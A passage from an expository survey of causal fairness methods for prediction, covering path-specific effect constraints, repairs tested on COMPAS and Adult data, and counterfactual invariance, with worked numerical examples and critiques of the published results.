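Nabi and Shpitser tested the method in 2018 on records of black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida. Race was the protected attribute, the number of prior convictions was the resolving variable, and age and sex were covariates. The outcome was whether the defendant reoffended within two years. Their models were sums of many small decision trees, which they fitted by drawing random samples of plausible models.

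| Model | NDE of being black (odds ratio) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 1.3 | 67.8% |
| Constrained | between 0.95 and 1.05 | 66.4% |
| Race left out | not given | 64.0% |

Without the constraint, changing race from white to black while keeping prior convictions the same would multiply the odds of reoffending by 1.3. The repair lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, while leaving race out lowered it by 3.8. Nabi and Shpitser take this as support for constraining the effect instead of discarding an informative feature. They add that leaving out race "does not in fact remove discrimination". In this graph, though, leaving it out does remove the direct effect from the predictions, because the only remaining inputs are prior convictions and the covariates. The constrained model can be more accurate because it may still use race, as long as the average effect stays within the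 bounds. Nabi and Shpitser give no margins of error for the accuracies.

In the Adult data, they counted the direct effect of sex on income and all the effects that pass through marital status as unfair. The odds ratio was 3.16, which means that women's odds of a high income would be 3.16 times as high if their sex and marital status were as for men. About 11% of the women in the data have high incomes, and this change would raise the share to about 28%. The increase of 17 percentage points is similar to the effect through marital status that Zhang and colleagues found.

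The constraint again limited the odds ratio to between 0.95 and 1.05, and accuracy fell from 82% to 72%. About 76% of the people in the dataset have low incomes, so a program that predicted a low income for everyone would be more accurate than the repaired model, and sex would have no effect on its predictions.

The model without sex was 42% accurate, which is hard to believe, because reversing all its predictions would have raised its accuracy to 58%. Removing one feature and refitting a logistic model should not lower accuracy that much, so there was probably an error in the fitting or the evaluation. The result is therefore not good evidence against dropping the attribute.

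### An odds ratio of 2.1 from a model without race

Nabi and Shpitser also tested whether COMPAS itself discriminates. Its formula is secret, so they divided the scores into high and low and trained a model to predict a high score from prior convictions, age and sex. They left out race because COMPAS does not use it. They then estimated the NDE, requiring only that p(Y | R, C) match this model, and obtained an odds ratio of 2.1. They concluded that COMPAS is probably "severely discriminatory".

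The result is puzzling because a function of R and C alone cannot have a direct effect that bypasses R. If Ŷ = h(R, C), then for every person

Ŷ(a, R(a′)) = h(R(a′), C) = Ŷ(a′)

so the difference is zero and the odds ratio is 1.

The 2.1 must therefore come from something other than the function h. Their constraint fixes only an average over the two racial groups:

p(Y = 1 | r, c) = Σ p(Y = 1 | a, r, c) p(a | r, c)

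where the sum runs over the values of a. Consider defendants of the same age and sex with the same number of prior convictions. Suppose half of them are black and half of them have high scores. This is compatible with a rate of 50% in each group, which gives an odds ratio of 1. It is equally compatible with high scores for 59.2% of the black defendants and 40.8% of the white defendants, which gives an odds ratio of 2.1. The constraint does not distinguish between these cases, so the difference has to come from the recorded scores.

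Most naturally read, 2.1 describes the real COMPAS scores. These depend on much more than age, sex and prior convictions. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, the tool's input is based on 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents have ever been in jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. If the answers differ by race among people with the same number of convictions, the scores will too. With convictions as the only resolving variable, all of race's influence through these answers counts as direct, provided it is causal and not the result of confounding.

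On this reading, the estimate could support a charge of discrimination only against the actual tool, and only if none of the other questions is an acceptable basis for a score. It does not apply to the race-blind approximation, whose odds ratio is 1. Nabi and Shpitser also describe the estimate of 2.1 as a change in the odds of recidivism, although the outcome in this calculation is the score.

In the example above, an odds ratio of 2.1 corresponds to a difference of 18 percentage points, which is large compared with Plečko and Bareinboim's estimate of about 6. They also held the current charge fixed, which may account for part of the gap.

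### Cutting arrows when the effect is not identified

Both repairs need an effect that the data can determine. Zhang and colleagues propose a way to continue when a recanting witness prevents this. Suppose race affects education, and a lender may use education and income but has no justification for using the Zip code. The graph contains these paths:

- race → education → loan
- race → education → Zip code → loan
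- race → education → Zip code → income → loan

The first path is acceptable, but Zhang and colleagues count the other two as discriminatory because those paths pass through the Zip code. Education is therefore a recanting witness. For each parent of the decision, their algorithm deletes the arrow from that parent to the decision if a path leads from the witness through a redlining attribute to the parent. Here it deletes the arrows from the Zip code and from income, then finds a new decision table that uses only the remaining parents.

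Nabi and Shpitser call this repair ad hoc and say it rests on a misunderstanding of what it means for an effect not to be identified. They argue that if discrimination is a path-specific effect and the data cannot determine it, nobody can remove it without further assumptions. For decisions such as parole, they prefer "failure today and a better method tomorrow" to a correction that leaves discriminatory practices in place.

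Cutting arrows cannot measure past discrimination, but a lender can choose which inputs its new predictor will use. If the predictor uses neither the Zip code nor income, no influence can reach it along the last two paths, and we don't need to know how large that influence used to be. Cutting the arrows is then a decision about the new predictor's design and does not misrepresent the past. This approach still depends on having the right graph, because an undiscovered path from the Zip code to one of the remaining inputs would remain after the cut.

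In this example, however, the lender would have to ignore income, which Zhang and colleagues regard as a reasonable basis for refusing a loan. They cut the arrow because income comes after the Zip code in the graph, and would do so even if most differences in income had nothing to do with where people live. A lender that could measure the reasons for those differences might be able to keep the acceptable part of income's influence, but this requires the additional information that Nabi and Shpitser ask for.

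## Predicting new cases after the repair, and later methods

A repaired distribution describes a population without the unfair effect, but the people a lender or employer scores next come from the real population, where the effect persists. Nabi and Shpitser criticise Zhang and colleagues for ignoring this difference by repairing the training data but then applying the classifier to new people's unaltered features.

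In the previous section's example of two university departments, department 1 favours men by 20 percentage points and department 2 favours women by 20. Because 80% of women apply to department 1, the direct effect of being a man is 12 points. One way to make it zero is to keep the admission rates and suppose that half of women apply to each department, so that the two 20-point gaps cancel. But 80% of next year's female applicants will still choose department 1, so a predictor that uses the same rates will have a direct effect of 12 points on them.

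### Keeping only the unchanged features

Nabi and Shpitser's solution is to use only the features whose distribution the repair left unchanged. Call this set K, so that p*(K) = p(K). A new person's values for these features could equally well have come from the repaired population. The other features might have had different values there, and nothing determines which, so Nabi and Shpitser average over them. The score is

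Ŷ = E*[Y | K],

the mean outcome under p* among people with the same K.

What K contains depends on how the repair estimates the unfair effect. The plug-in estimator involves the outcome and mediator models, which leaves A and C in K, and the score is

E*[Y | A, C] = Σ_r E*[Y | A, r, C] p*(r | A, C).

The weighted and triply robust estimators also involve the model for A, so the score, E*[Y | C], depends only on C. A person's own value of R does not affect their score in either case.

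Nabi and Shpitser think some loss of information is unavoidable, because using all the information as effectively as possible makes predictions discriminatory. The loss can be large. Their repaired model for the Adult data scored people using only sex, age and nationality, while the unconstrained model also used marital status, education, occupation and working hours. This probably explains much of the fall in accuracy from 82% to 72%.

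### A fair outcome with an unfair score

Averaging over R can also create a direct effect. Let R = 2A + U, where U has mean zero, and let the repaired outcome be Y = 1.5R + noise. This is the model that resulted from dropping A from the regression in the previous section. A affects this outcome only through R, so the NDE is zero. But the plug-in score is

E*[Y | A] = 1.5 × 2A = 3A,

plus a constant.

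Suppose two applicants both have a test result of 2, but one has A = 0 and the other has A = 1. The repaired model expects the same outcome for both, yet the second applicant gets a score 3 points higher. Two applicants with A = 1 get the same score even if one did far better on the test. Changing A from 0 to 1 while holding R fixed raises the score by 3, so the direct effect of A on the score is 3, compared with only 2 for the recorded outcome before the repair.

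The same thing happens whenever the score is E*[Y | A, C]. Since the score does not use R, its direct effect is

Σ (E*[Y | a, c] − E*[Y | a′, c]) p(c),

summed over c. If C accounts for all confounding, this is the total effect of A on Y under p*. The repair has made the direct part zero, so what remains is the indirect effect. Averaging therefore turns an accepted influence through the test into a direct influence of A on the score.

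The employer has the applicant's own test result but replaces it with the average for their group. The same applicant with the same result would therefore have received a different score had A been different. The *Carson* test forbids this, even if a defender argues that the score only passes on an influence everyone had agreed to accept.

If its models are correct, the plug-in repair guarantees that the direct effect on the outcome Y is zero under p*, but it guarantees nothing about the predictor Ŷ. With the weighted estimator, as in the previous section's simulation, the direct effect on the score is zero, but the direct effect on the outcome under the repaired distribution can still be large.

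The averaging wasn't necessary in the linear example. The repair changed only the equation for Y, so R has the same distribution as before, and the predictor 1.5R has zero direct effect for real applicants. Nabi and Shpitser's rule discards R whenever the estimator includes a model for R, even if the repair doesn't change that model.

### Fair policies

*Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2019) extended the approach from predictions to decisions that affect later outcomes. Its example is a child-abuse hotline, where screeners decide which families a caseworker should visit. Race should not affect this decision or later outcomes, such as whether the child is taken away, except through accepted family characteristics. The constraint is therefore meant to cover both the decision, which takes the place of Ŷ, and the outcome Y.

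The agency wants to be free to choose the best decision rule, and it doesn't control what happens after a visit. The method therefore changes only the models for race and the mediators. The decision rule may not use a family's recorded race or mediators, so it either averages over them or replaces them with random draws from the constrained models.

According to the main theorem, the unfair effects on decisions and outcomes are then zero for any decision rule and any process that generates the outcomes. This cannot be true in general. Suppose the agency visits every family of one race and no family of the other. The direct effect of race on the decision is 100 percentage points, and no change to the distribution of race or mediators can reduce it. The ban on using recorded race and mediators keeps the effect on the decision at zero, because a single decision based only on background covariates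 cannot respond to race. The effect on outcomes may not be zero, because courts or hospitals may still treat the families differently.

In simulated two-stage decisions, the observed decisions gave an average utility of 4.8. Depending on the learning method, the best unrestricted rules achieved 7.2 or 7.6 and the fair rules achieved 6.1 or 6.3, so the fair rules kept about half of the improvement.

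Nabi and colleagues also applied the method to 5,278 defendants in the COMPAS data, treating a score of 7 or more as a decision to detain. They had to invent a utility function, which included a penalty for releasing someone who reoffends. For most values of this penalty, the fair rule narrowed the racial gap in detention without closing it. If the rule ignores race and prior convictions, as the method requires, the remaining gap can come only from differences in age and sex. When the penalty was more than three times the penalty for detaining someone, both the fair and the unrestricted rules led to more detentions than the observed scores did.

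### Making the effect a single parameter

To make the original repair easier to compute, Nabi and colleagues rewrite the outcome model in the 2022 version of *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* so that the effect is a single coefficient. For the NDE, with A equal to 0 or 1 and 0 as the baseline, the model is

E[Y | a, r, c] = w₀ + w_a a + f(a, r, c) − f̄(a),

where f̄(a) = Σ f(a, r, c) p(r | a′, c) p(c), summed over r and c. The function f can include curves and interactions, and it is zero when r and c are zero.

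Averaging both sides over r and c with weights p(r | a′, c) p(c) turns the left side into E[Y(a, R(a′))], by the mediation formula. On the right, f averages to f̄(a), so the last two terms cancel and leave w₀ + w_a a. The NDE is therefore w_a, and setting this coefficient to zero removes the effect whatever shape f has. The same approach works for any identified path-specific effect that includes the direct arrow from A to Y.

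The constraint applies to the model of the outcome Y. To make predictions without averaging, Nabi and colleagues add the new people to the training data as records with missing outcomes, then fill in those outcomes using all of each person's features. A "hybrid" method also reweights the covariates C as part of the repair, which brings p* closer to p. The table shows the mean squared prediction error in two simulations, one with an NDE of 2.19 and one with an unfair effect of 2.39 along several paths.

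| Method | Error, NDE | Error, several paths |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1.00 | not given |
| Original repair (2018) | 3.50 | 2.48 |
| Single parameter | 3.38 | 1.91 |
| Hybrid, with reweighted covariates | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| Single parameter and reweighting | 1.57 | not given |

The hybrid method is almost as accurate as unconstrained prediction, but its guarantee applies to the reweighted population. As in the two-department example, changing the mix of people can make the average effect zero while the predictor treats real people much as before. Nabi and colleagues report the effect under p*, but not the direct effect on the scores in the original population.

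### Constraining the predictor itself

*Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, by Nabi and David Benkeser, places the constraint on Ŷ. It asks which function of A, R and C has the smallest mean squared error among those with no unfair effect. For the NDE, the answer is a formula. Let h be the best unconstrained predictor, θ its NDE, and

D(a, r, c) = (2a − 1)/p(a | c) × p(r | a′, c)/p(r | a, c).

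Multiplying any predictor by D and averaging over the population gives that predictor's NDE. The best predictor with no direct effect is therefore

h* = h − θD / E[D²],

because multiplying h* by D and averaging gives θ − θ = 0. The constraint adds θ²/E[D²] to the mean squared error.

If half of the applicants to the two departments are men and 80% of the men apply to department 2, then θ = 0.12 and E[D²] = 8.5.

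| Applicants | Share of all | D | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, department 1 | 40% | −2 | 40% | 42.8% |
| Women, department 2 | 10% | −2 | 60% | 62.8% |
| Men, department 1 | 10% | 8 | 60% | 48.7% |
| Men, department 2 | 40% | 0.5 | 40% | 39.3% |

The NDE is now zero, but men in department 1 lose 11 points while men in department 2 lose less than one. The gap against men in department 2 grows from 20 points to 23.5. Nabi and Benkeser warn that some groups bear most of the correction, and suggest that constraints within levels of the covariates may sometimes be more suitable.

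The imbalance can be much worse. In the linear example before any repair, Y = 2A + R + noise and R = 2A + U. If U is standard normal and the groups are equally large, the correction in the group with A = 1 is about 0.27 points for someone with R = 0 but 14.5 points for someone with R = −2, because low test scores are so rare in that group. About 98% of the group have a positive R and keep at least 1.7 points of their 2-point direct advantage, so it takes extreme penalties for a few people to bring the average to zero.

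Nabi and Benkeser prove that the constraint can hold in large samples even if the outcome regression is wrong, provided that D is estimated correctly. This reverses the 2018 advice about estimators. The correction has to cancel the direct effect in the regression's predictions, which may differ from the effect on the recorded outcome when the regression is wrong. The plug-in estimator measures the effect in the predictions because it averages them, while the weighted estimator measures the effect on the recorded outcome. In simulations with a wrong regression, the plug-in version removed the effect in large samples and the weighted version did not. The triply robust version also seemed to leave some of it, though less clearly.

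### Correcting each person's features

Chiappa and Gillam also apply their criterion to Ŷ, but for each person rather than on average. They object that averaging discards useful information about individuals. Their method keeps each feature and removes only the part that came through an unfair path.

In the running example with λ = 0, the unfair path goes from A through the proxy X. The method calculates each person's noise term from their features, recalculates X with A at its baseline value and predicts from the corrected X. For the earlier person with A = 1, R = 3 and X = 4, this lowers the prediction from 5 to 3.5. Someone with the same A and R but X = 8 would get a corrected prediction of 5.5, so the predictions still reflect individual differences in X. In this linear model, the correction is equivalent to setting λ to −1.5. It therefore uses A explicitly to offset the proxy, which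 may raise the legal objections mentioned earlier.

The guarantee depends on having the right equations. If the true equation for X contains a curved term that the model omits, the estimated noise will include that term and may differ between the groups. Chiappa and Gillam therefore use neural networks to infer a hidden variable for each feature that needs correcting, and they penalise differences in that variable's distribution between the two groups. The correction can still be wrong for an individual when the distributions are equal, because equal distributions do not determine what value of the feature a particular woman would have had as a man.

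Chiappa and Gillam tested the method on Berkeley data altered to discriminate against women. Predictions were 71.6% accurate using both sex and department, and 67.9% accurate using department alone. The corrected predictions reached 67.1%, so the method lost little legitimate information. On the Adult data, corrected accuracy was 80.2% after 8,000 training steps, compared with 72% for Nabi and Shpitser's repair, but it fell to 74.0% after 20,000 steps, no better than a trivial classifier. Chiappa and Gillam report the accuracies and the remaining differences in the hidden variables, but not the unfair effect in the corrected predictions, so the results are better evidence of how much accuracy the method loses than of whether it removes the unfair effect.

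### Matching the effects along accepted paths

None of these constraints restricts the accepted paths. Plečko and Bareinboim also require that an accepted path carry the same effect to Ŷ as to Y. The linear example shows how much this requirement matters. The table gives the effects of several predictors, without their constants, and the amount each adds to the smallest possible mean squared error.

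| Predictor | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2A + R (unconstrained) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3A (repaired, with R averaged out) | 3 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 1.5R (A left out) | 0 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Nabi and Benkeser's correction | 0 | 3.93 | 0.04 |
| R | 0 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Same score for everyone | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |

If only the path through the test is acceptable, R is the only predictor here that meets the requirement. Nabi and Benkeser's correction is much more accurate than R, but it reduces the total effect only from 4 to 3.93, because it nominally removes the direct effect while increasing the effect through the test by nearly the same amount. The averaged score 3A is the worst choice, since it is less accurate than R and has a larger direct effect than the unconstrained predictor.

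Plečko and Bareinboim derive the requirement from predictive parity, the condition that people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group. They show that a predictor meets this condition by reflecting the effect of A on Y. Choosing for each path whether to match its effect or remove it gives a range of criteria between predictive parity and demographic parity.

Their COMPAS results also make it possible to check the accepted paths. The table shows how being non-white rather than white changes three quantities, in percentage points with 95% margins of error. The third row is the part of the gap due to age and sex differences that race did not cause.

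| Source of the difference | Actual reoffending | COMPAS prediction | New predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | −0.1 ± 2.6 | 6.0 ± 3.0 | −0.7 ± 1.1 |
| Through offence history and charge | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 7.7 ± 1.5 | 0.3 ± 2.0 |
| Age and sex | 3.2 ± 1.5 | 3.8 ± 1.6 | 2.8 ± 1.2 |

Plečko and Bareinboim assume that a court accepts only age and sex, so they built the new predictor to remove the other two effects. But the second row suggests that COMPAS might fail even if the court accepted offence history, because the effect in that row is 7.7 points in the tool's predictions and only 5.1 in actual reoffending. The margins of error overlap slightly, so this is not conclusive.

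The requirement also uses the recorded outcome as its standard. If police are more likely to detect reoffending in some neighbourhoods, a predictor that matches the effect on recorded reoffending will reproduce that difference in its scores.

### What each constraint costs

Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, measure how much prediction error increases when each effect is removed from Ŷ. A path's excess loss is the increase from also removing the effect along that path, while the effects along the accepted paths still match those in the outcome.

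In the linear example, removing the direct effect first adds 1 to the error, and then removing the indirect effect adds another 4. In the opposite order, removing the indirect effect costs 2 and the direct effect costs 3. The total is 5 either way, but the share assigned to each path depends on the order. Plecko and Bareinboim average over all orders, which gives 2 for the direct effect and 3 for the indirect one. Since each removal reduces the gap between the groups by 2 points, the direct effect is the cheaper one to remove. (Their own linear example has a small error, because it treats A and the mediator as independent when calculating the total cost.)

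For real data, neural networks are trained with a penalty on each unwanted or mismatched effect. A search finds the smallest penalty at which statistical tests no longer detect a violation. This is a weak standard for small datasets, where a test can easily miss a real effect.

With US census data on salaries, removing the indirect effect of sex reduced accuracy the most, while removing the direct effect narrowed the gap the most relative to the accuracy lost. For the COMPAS data, accuracy means how well the scores ranked people who reoffended above those who did not. Removing the effect through offence history and charge lowered this measure by about 12% and the racial gap by 5 percentage points. Removing the part due to age and sex lowered accuracy by 6% and the gap by 3 points, and removing the direct effect lowered accuracy very little.

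Plecko and Bareinboim conclude that, from a causal point of view, fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. This holds for accuracy in predicting the recorded outcome. When that outcome is a discriminatory past decision, a fair predictor's output has to differ from it, and part of the lost accuracy comes from removing the discrimination.

### Continuous attributes

Most of these methods compare two values of A. An attribute such as age has many pairs of values, and it could have no direct effect on the prediction between 30 and 50 but a large one between 50 and 65. An alternative is to constrain the derivative of the predictor Ŷ with respect to A, which measures how fast the prediction changes as A changes.

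In the running example, the derivative of the prediction is λ + 1.5 along paths that bypass R and 3 along paths through R. Setting λ to −1.5 makes the derivative along the paths that bypass R zero at every value of A, so the direct effect between any two values of A is also zero. For a curved predictor, the derivative can be zero on average but not everywhere, and the direct effect between two values can then be nonzero. If a score equals (age − 40)² and applicants' ages are spread symmetrically around 40, the average derivative is zero, but an applicant aged 60 scores 400 points more than one aged 40.

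## Counterfactual invariance: definitions, tests and training

A constraint on an average effect allows a predictor to treat individuals very differently, as long as the differences cancel. Counterfactual invariance requires the prediction to stay the same when the protected attribute changes. Some researchers require this of each person's prediction, while others require only the distribution of predictions within some group to stay the same.

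### Equal predictions for every person

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, introduced the idea to formalise tests of text classifiers. A tester changes a detail that should not matter, such as "Mexican" to "Indian" in a restaurant review, and checks whether the predicted sentiment changes. A predictor is counterfactually invariant if, for every pair of values a and a′,

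Ŷ(a) = Ŷ(a′) with probability 1.

We can call this total invariance, because every other variable is allowed to change when A changes. In the running example, Ŷ = (λ + 4.5)A + 1.5U1 + 0.5U2, so total invariance requires λ = −4.5. The person with U1 = 1 and U2 = −2 then gets a prediction of 0.5 whatever their value of A.

The main criterion of Kusner and colleagues, counterfactual fairness, looks weaker because it compares probabilities. Let X stand for all recorded features except A. For every person with X = x and A = a, every prediction y and every other value a′, it requires

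P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

As in their path-specific criterion, x and a provide information about the person's noise terms, but here every feature may change when A changes. Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that the two definitions are equivalent when the predictor is a fixed function of recorded features. Given x and a, the actual prediction then has probability 1 on the left side. It must also have probability 1 on the right side, so the counterfactual prediction equals the actual one.

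The definitions can differ for a predictor that adds a fresh random number at each run, because the outputs of two runs can have the same distribution even though they almost never agree exactly. Kusner and colleagues prefer their version, which requires only equal distributions, partly because it is unclear whether such added randomness is unfair.

One of their examples shows how an invariant predictor can use a feature that A affects. A car insurer wants to predict accident risk. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a linear version, let U be aggressiveness, X = A + U the preference for red, and Y = U the risk, where A and U are independent and have variance 1.

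- A regression of Y on X alone gives the prediction 0.5X. Raising A by one unit raises X by one and the prediction by 0.5.
- A regression on both X and A gives X − A, which equals U and does not respond to A at all.

Here, leaving race out of the regression makes a fair predictor unfair. But including race does not always make the predictor fair. If the feature X also affected the outcome, so that Y = U + X, the regression on X and race A would give 2X − A. Since X = A + U, this equals A + 2U, which rises by one unit when A does.

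### Equal distributions within a group

Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, let the analyst choose a set W of observed variables and require

P(Ŷ(a) = y | W = w) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | W = w)

for all values a, a′ and w. Fawkes and Evans use a similar definition that always includes A among the conditions. The choice of W determines how strong the requirement is. For a predictor that is a fixed function of its inputs, the possibilities range as follows, from strongest to weakest.

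| Variables in W | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|
| A and all the predictor's inputs | the prediction for every person |
| A few covariates, such as age | the distribution of predictions among people of the same age |
| None | the distribution of predictions in the whole population |

Each requirement implies the ones below it, because two distributions that are equal within each smaller group remain equal when averaged over a larger one. Even the weakest requirement implies that the total effect is zero.

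None of the implications works in reverse. Fawkes and Evans prove this with the rule Y = A XOR U, which is like the coin rule from Loftus and colleagues. Y is 1 when A differs from a fair coin U and 0 when they agree. Changing A reverses every person's outcome, but the share of people with Y = 1 is one half under either value of A. The same is true among people of the same age, or with the same value of any other variable unrelated to A and U.

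The equality fails when W contains the outcome as well as A. If A = 0 and Y = 1, we know that U = 1 and that Y would be 0 if A were 1. This is why the requirement is so strong when we condition on all of a fixed predictor's inputs, which determine its prediction.

### Invariance with the resolving variables held fixed

All the definitions so far let R respond to A. Invariance at fixed R is a separate requirement, that

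Ŷ(a, r) = Ŷ(a′, r)

for every person and every value r of the resolving variables. In the running example,

Ŷ(a, r) = λa + r + 0.5(3a + r + U2) = (λ + 1.5)a + 1.5r + 0.5U2,

so this kind of invariance requires λ = −1.5. Total invariance requires −4.5, so no predictor of this form has both. The path-specific criterion of Kusner and colleagues comes close to invariance at fixed R, but it holds R only at the value each person actually has and compares distributions.

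The insurance example also shows that a predictor can be counterfactually invariant without being invariant at fixed R. If two drivers both have X = 1, but one has A = 0 and the other has A = 1, their values of U are 1 and 0, so the predictor X − A gives them scores of 1 and 0. An auditor who compares drivers with the same taste in cars will find a one-point gap between the groups, although neither driver's score would change if their race did. If the insurer had good reason to accept X as a resolving variable, the predictor would fail invariance at fixed R. This difference matters for the natural direct effect, which also measures the effect of changing A without letting R respond.

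### Building a counterfactually fair predictor

The simplest way to achieve total invariance is to use only variables that A does not affect (its non-descendants), but there are often hardly any. Kusner and colleagues wanted to predict the first-year grades of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools from race, sex, earlier grades and an entrance test score. They believed that race and sex influence both the earlier grades and the test score, so they had no recorded feature left to use.

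They therefore tried two methods that need stronger assumptions. The first assumes that there is a hidden variable, the student's knowledge, that race and sex do not affect, and estimates it from the grades and test score. The second assumes that race and sex shift each score by a fixed amount. It predicts the scores from race and sex, then uses only the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores.

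| Inputs | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Race, sex, grades and test score | 0.873 |
| Grades and test score | 0.894 |
| Residuals of grades and test score | 0.918 |
| Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The loss in accuracy seems small. But Kusner and colleagues do not give the error of a model that predicts the same grade for everyone, so it is hard to tell how much useful information the fair predictors keep. The fairness of the last two predictors is also an assumption of the models that the data did not confirm. If race affected the spread of test scores as well as their average, for example, the residuals would still depend on race.

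To test the first two predictors, Kusner and colleagues assumed that the knowledge model was true and simulated students with a different race or sex. Changing race shifted the predictions, but changing sex made little difference. Sex hardly affects either score in the fitted model, so this apparent fairness is weak evidence of how the predictors would behave where sex has a larger effect.

Estimating a hidden variable raises a further problem. Their algorithm averages its prediction over the values of the hidden variable compatible with a person's features, and this average can change with A even if the hidden variable does not. Suppose knowledge is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. Members of one group pass a test if their knowledge is at least 1, while members of the other pass only if it is 2. A student with knowledge 1 would pass in the first group and get an estimate of 1.5, the average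 of 1 and 2. In the second group, the same student would fail and get an estimate of 0.5, the average of 0 and 1. The average estimate is 1 in both groups, so comparing group averages would not reveal the problem.

The residual method avoids this because its equations determine each person's noise exactly. Its guarantee for individuals comes from that assumption.

### Which statistical tests an invariant predictor must pass

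Nobody observes both Ŷ(a) and Ŷ(a′) for the same person unless A affects nothing but the recorded attribute field. But invariance has consequences for ordinary data. Let S be a valid adjustment set for A and Ŷ, meaning a set of variables that blocks every non-causal path between them and contains nothing on a causal path or affected by a variable on one. Fawkes and Evans prove that an invariant Ŷ is independent of A among people with the same S. The argument has four steps:

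P(Ŷ = y | s, a) = P(Ŷ(a) = y | s, a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | s, a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | s, a′) = P(Ŷ = y | s, a′).

The first and last steps use consistency, the second uses invariance, and the third uses the absence of confounding among people with the same S.

This makes the right test depend on the causal graph. Veitch and colleagues had worked out the tests for some important cases.

- *The outcome causes the features.* A viewer's opinion of a film causes the words in the review. If the film's genre A is associated with the rating Y but does not cause it, an invariant predictor must be independent of A among reviews with the same Y. This is equalized odds.
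- *The features cause the outcome.* The text of a product review causes readers to vote it helpful. If A and Y share a hidden cause and nobody selected the data, an invariant predictor must be independent of A overall. This is demographic parity.
- *The features cause the outcome, but the data are a selected sample.* Suppose a review's chance of inclusion depends on A and Y, which share no hidden cause. The test is again equalized odds, provided that A and the features it does not affect contain all the information about Y.

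The wrong test can reject an invariant predictor. Suppose 80% of one group and 50% of another repay their loans, and the difference arises only because group membership and repayment share a common cause. A lender's predictor copies a financial record that shows exactly who will repay. Changing someone's group would not change their repayment or their prediction, so the predictor is invariant. It satisfies equalized odds, but it violates demographic parity because it approves 80% of one group and 50% of the other. Enforcing parity would make the predictor less accurate without making it more invariant.

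Kilbertus and colleagues reached the same two criteria by choosing different resolving variables. Veitch and colleagues choose between the criteria based on how the data arose, but leave open whether this is an ethically sound way to select a fairness criterion. Their first case excludes any effect of A on Y, so it does not cover settings where discrimination has lowered one group's real ability to repay.

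Veitch and colleagues trained language models with penalties based on these tests. Each penalty measures the distance between the distributions of predictions for different values of A, either overall or within each value of Y. In one experiment on clothing reviews, they planted a signal by changing the words "the" and "a", for example replacing "the" with "thexxxxx" when A was 1. The signal matched the review's rating 30% of the time, so a model could use it to predict the rating. After training, they switched the signal in each review and checked whether the predicted rating changed.

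Here the rating affects the text, so the right penalty is the one applied within each value of Y. It reduced the share of changed predictions to 1.4%. The other penalty reduced it to 2.8% at best, and only at a strength that lowered accuracy much more. When the researchers instead swapped positive and negative adjectives in unaltered reviews, the other penalty made one set of models more sensitive to the swap.

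### Why the tests cannot bound individual changes

These experiments are encouraging, but the researchers measured invariance on counterfactual reviews that they could write themselves. Without such examples, we can infer very little about individuals from the fact that a predictor passes the test.

Fawkes and Evans show this with the simplest case, in which A and a decision Y both equal 0 or 1 and there are no other variables. For each person, Y is always 0, always 1, equal to A, or equal to 1 − A. Suppose a share p of each group has Y = 0, so Y is independent of A. Let t be the unknown share of people for whom Y is always 0. The other three shares then follow from p and t.

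- Y is always 0: t
- Y is always 1: 1 − 2p + t
- Y equals A: p − t
- Y equals 1 − A: p − t

No share can be negative, so t lies between max(0, 2p − 1) and p. The decision would stay the same for the first two types, whose combined share is 1 − 2p + 2t. If half of each group gets the favourable decision, the data fit all of these populations equally well:

| Response to A | t = 0.5 | t = 0.25 | t = 0 |
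|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Always 1 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Equals A | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Equals 1 − A | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Decision unaffected by A | 100% | 50% | 0% |

More records would not narrow the range, and neither would a randomised experiment on A, because it would yield the same rates. Adding unrelated variables to the data would create more independences but leave the range unchanged. Fawkes and Evans conclude that no set of independences implies any bound on the probability that an individual's outcome would stay the same.

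The acceptance rate itself does bound t, however. If only 10% of each group gets the favourable decision, then p = 0.9 and t is at least 0.8, so at least 80% of people would get the same decision under either value of A. Even so, every person who was accepted might have been rejected under the other value.

Knowing the predictor's code does not solve the problem either. Suppose a program accepts everyone who passed a test, and half of each group passed. The auditor knows exactly what the program does with a pass or a fail, but not which people would have passed if their race or sex had been different.

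Of all the values of t that fit the data, only t = p gives invariance. Fawkes and Evans show more generally that, among discrete causal models that satisfy the required independences, the invariant ones form a set of measure zero, so such a model drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost certainly not be invariant. They therefore warn against inferring invariance from independence. The warning is sound, but real predictors are not chosen at random, and a developer who deliberately uses only non-descendants of A gets invariance by design.

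### When invariance leaves only the non-descendants

Fawkes and Evans also prove that, in almost all models where every variable is discrete, a function is invariant only if all its inputs are non-descendants of A. If A affects every available input, an invariant predictor must therefore give everyone the same score.

The proof treats a discrete model as a list of probabilities for all the combinations of noise. For a given function, invariance is a polynomial equation in these probabilities, and a polynomial is zero either everywhere or almost nowhere. So a single model in which the function is not invariant is enough to show that it is invariant almost nowhere. If the function uses a descendant of A, we can construct such a model by making a change in A switch that descendant between two values that give different outputs. There are finitely many such functions, so the models in which at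 least one of them is invariant still form a set of measure zero.

A predictor that uses a descendant of A can still be counterfactually invariant, but a small change in A's effect can break the invariance. In one of Fawkes and Evans's examples, setting A to 1 adds exactly 2 to a whole-number feature, so a predictor that depends only on whether the feature is odd or even is invariant. If A added 2 for most people but 1 for a few, the predictor would no longer be invariant.

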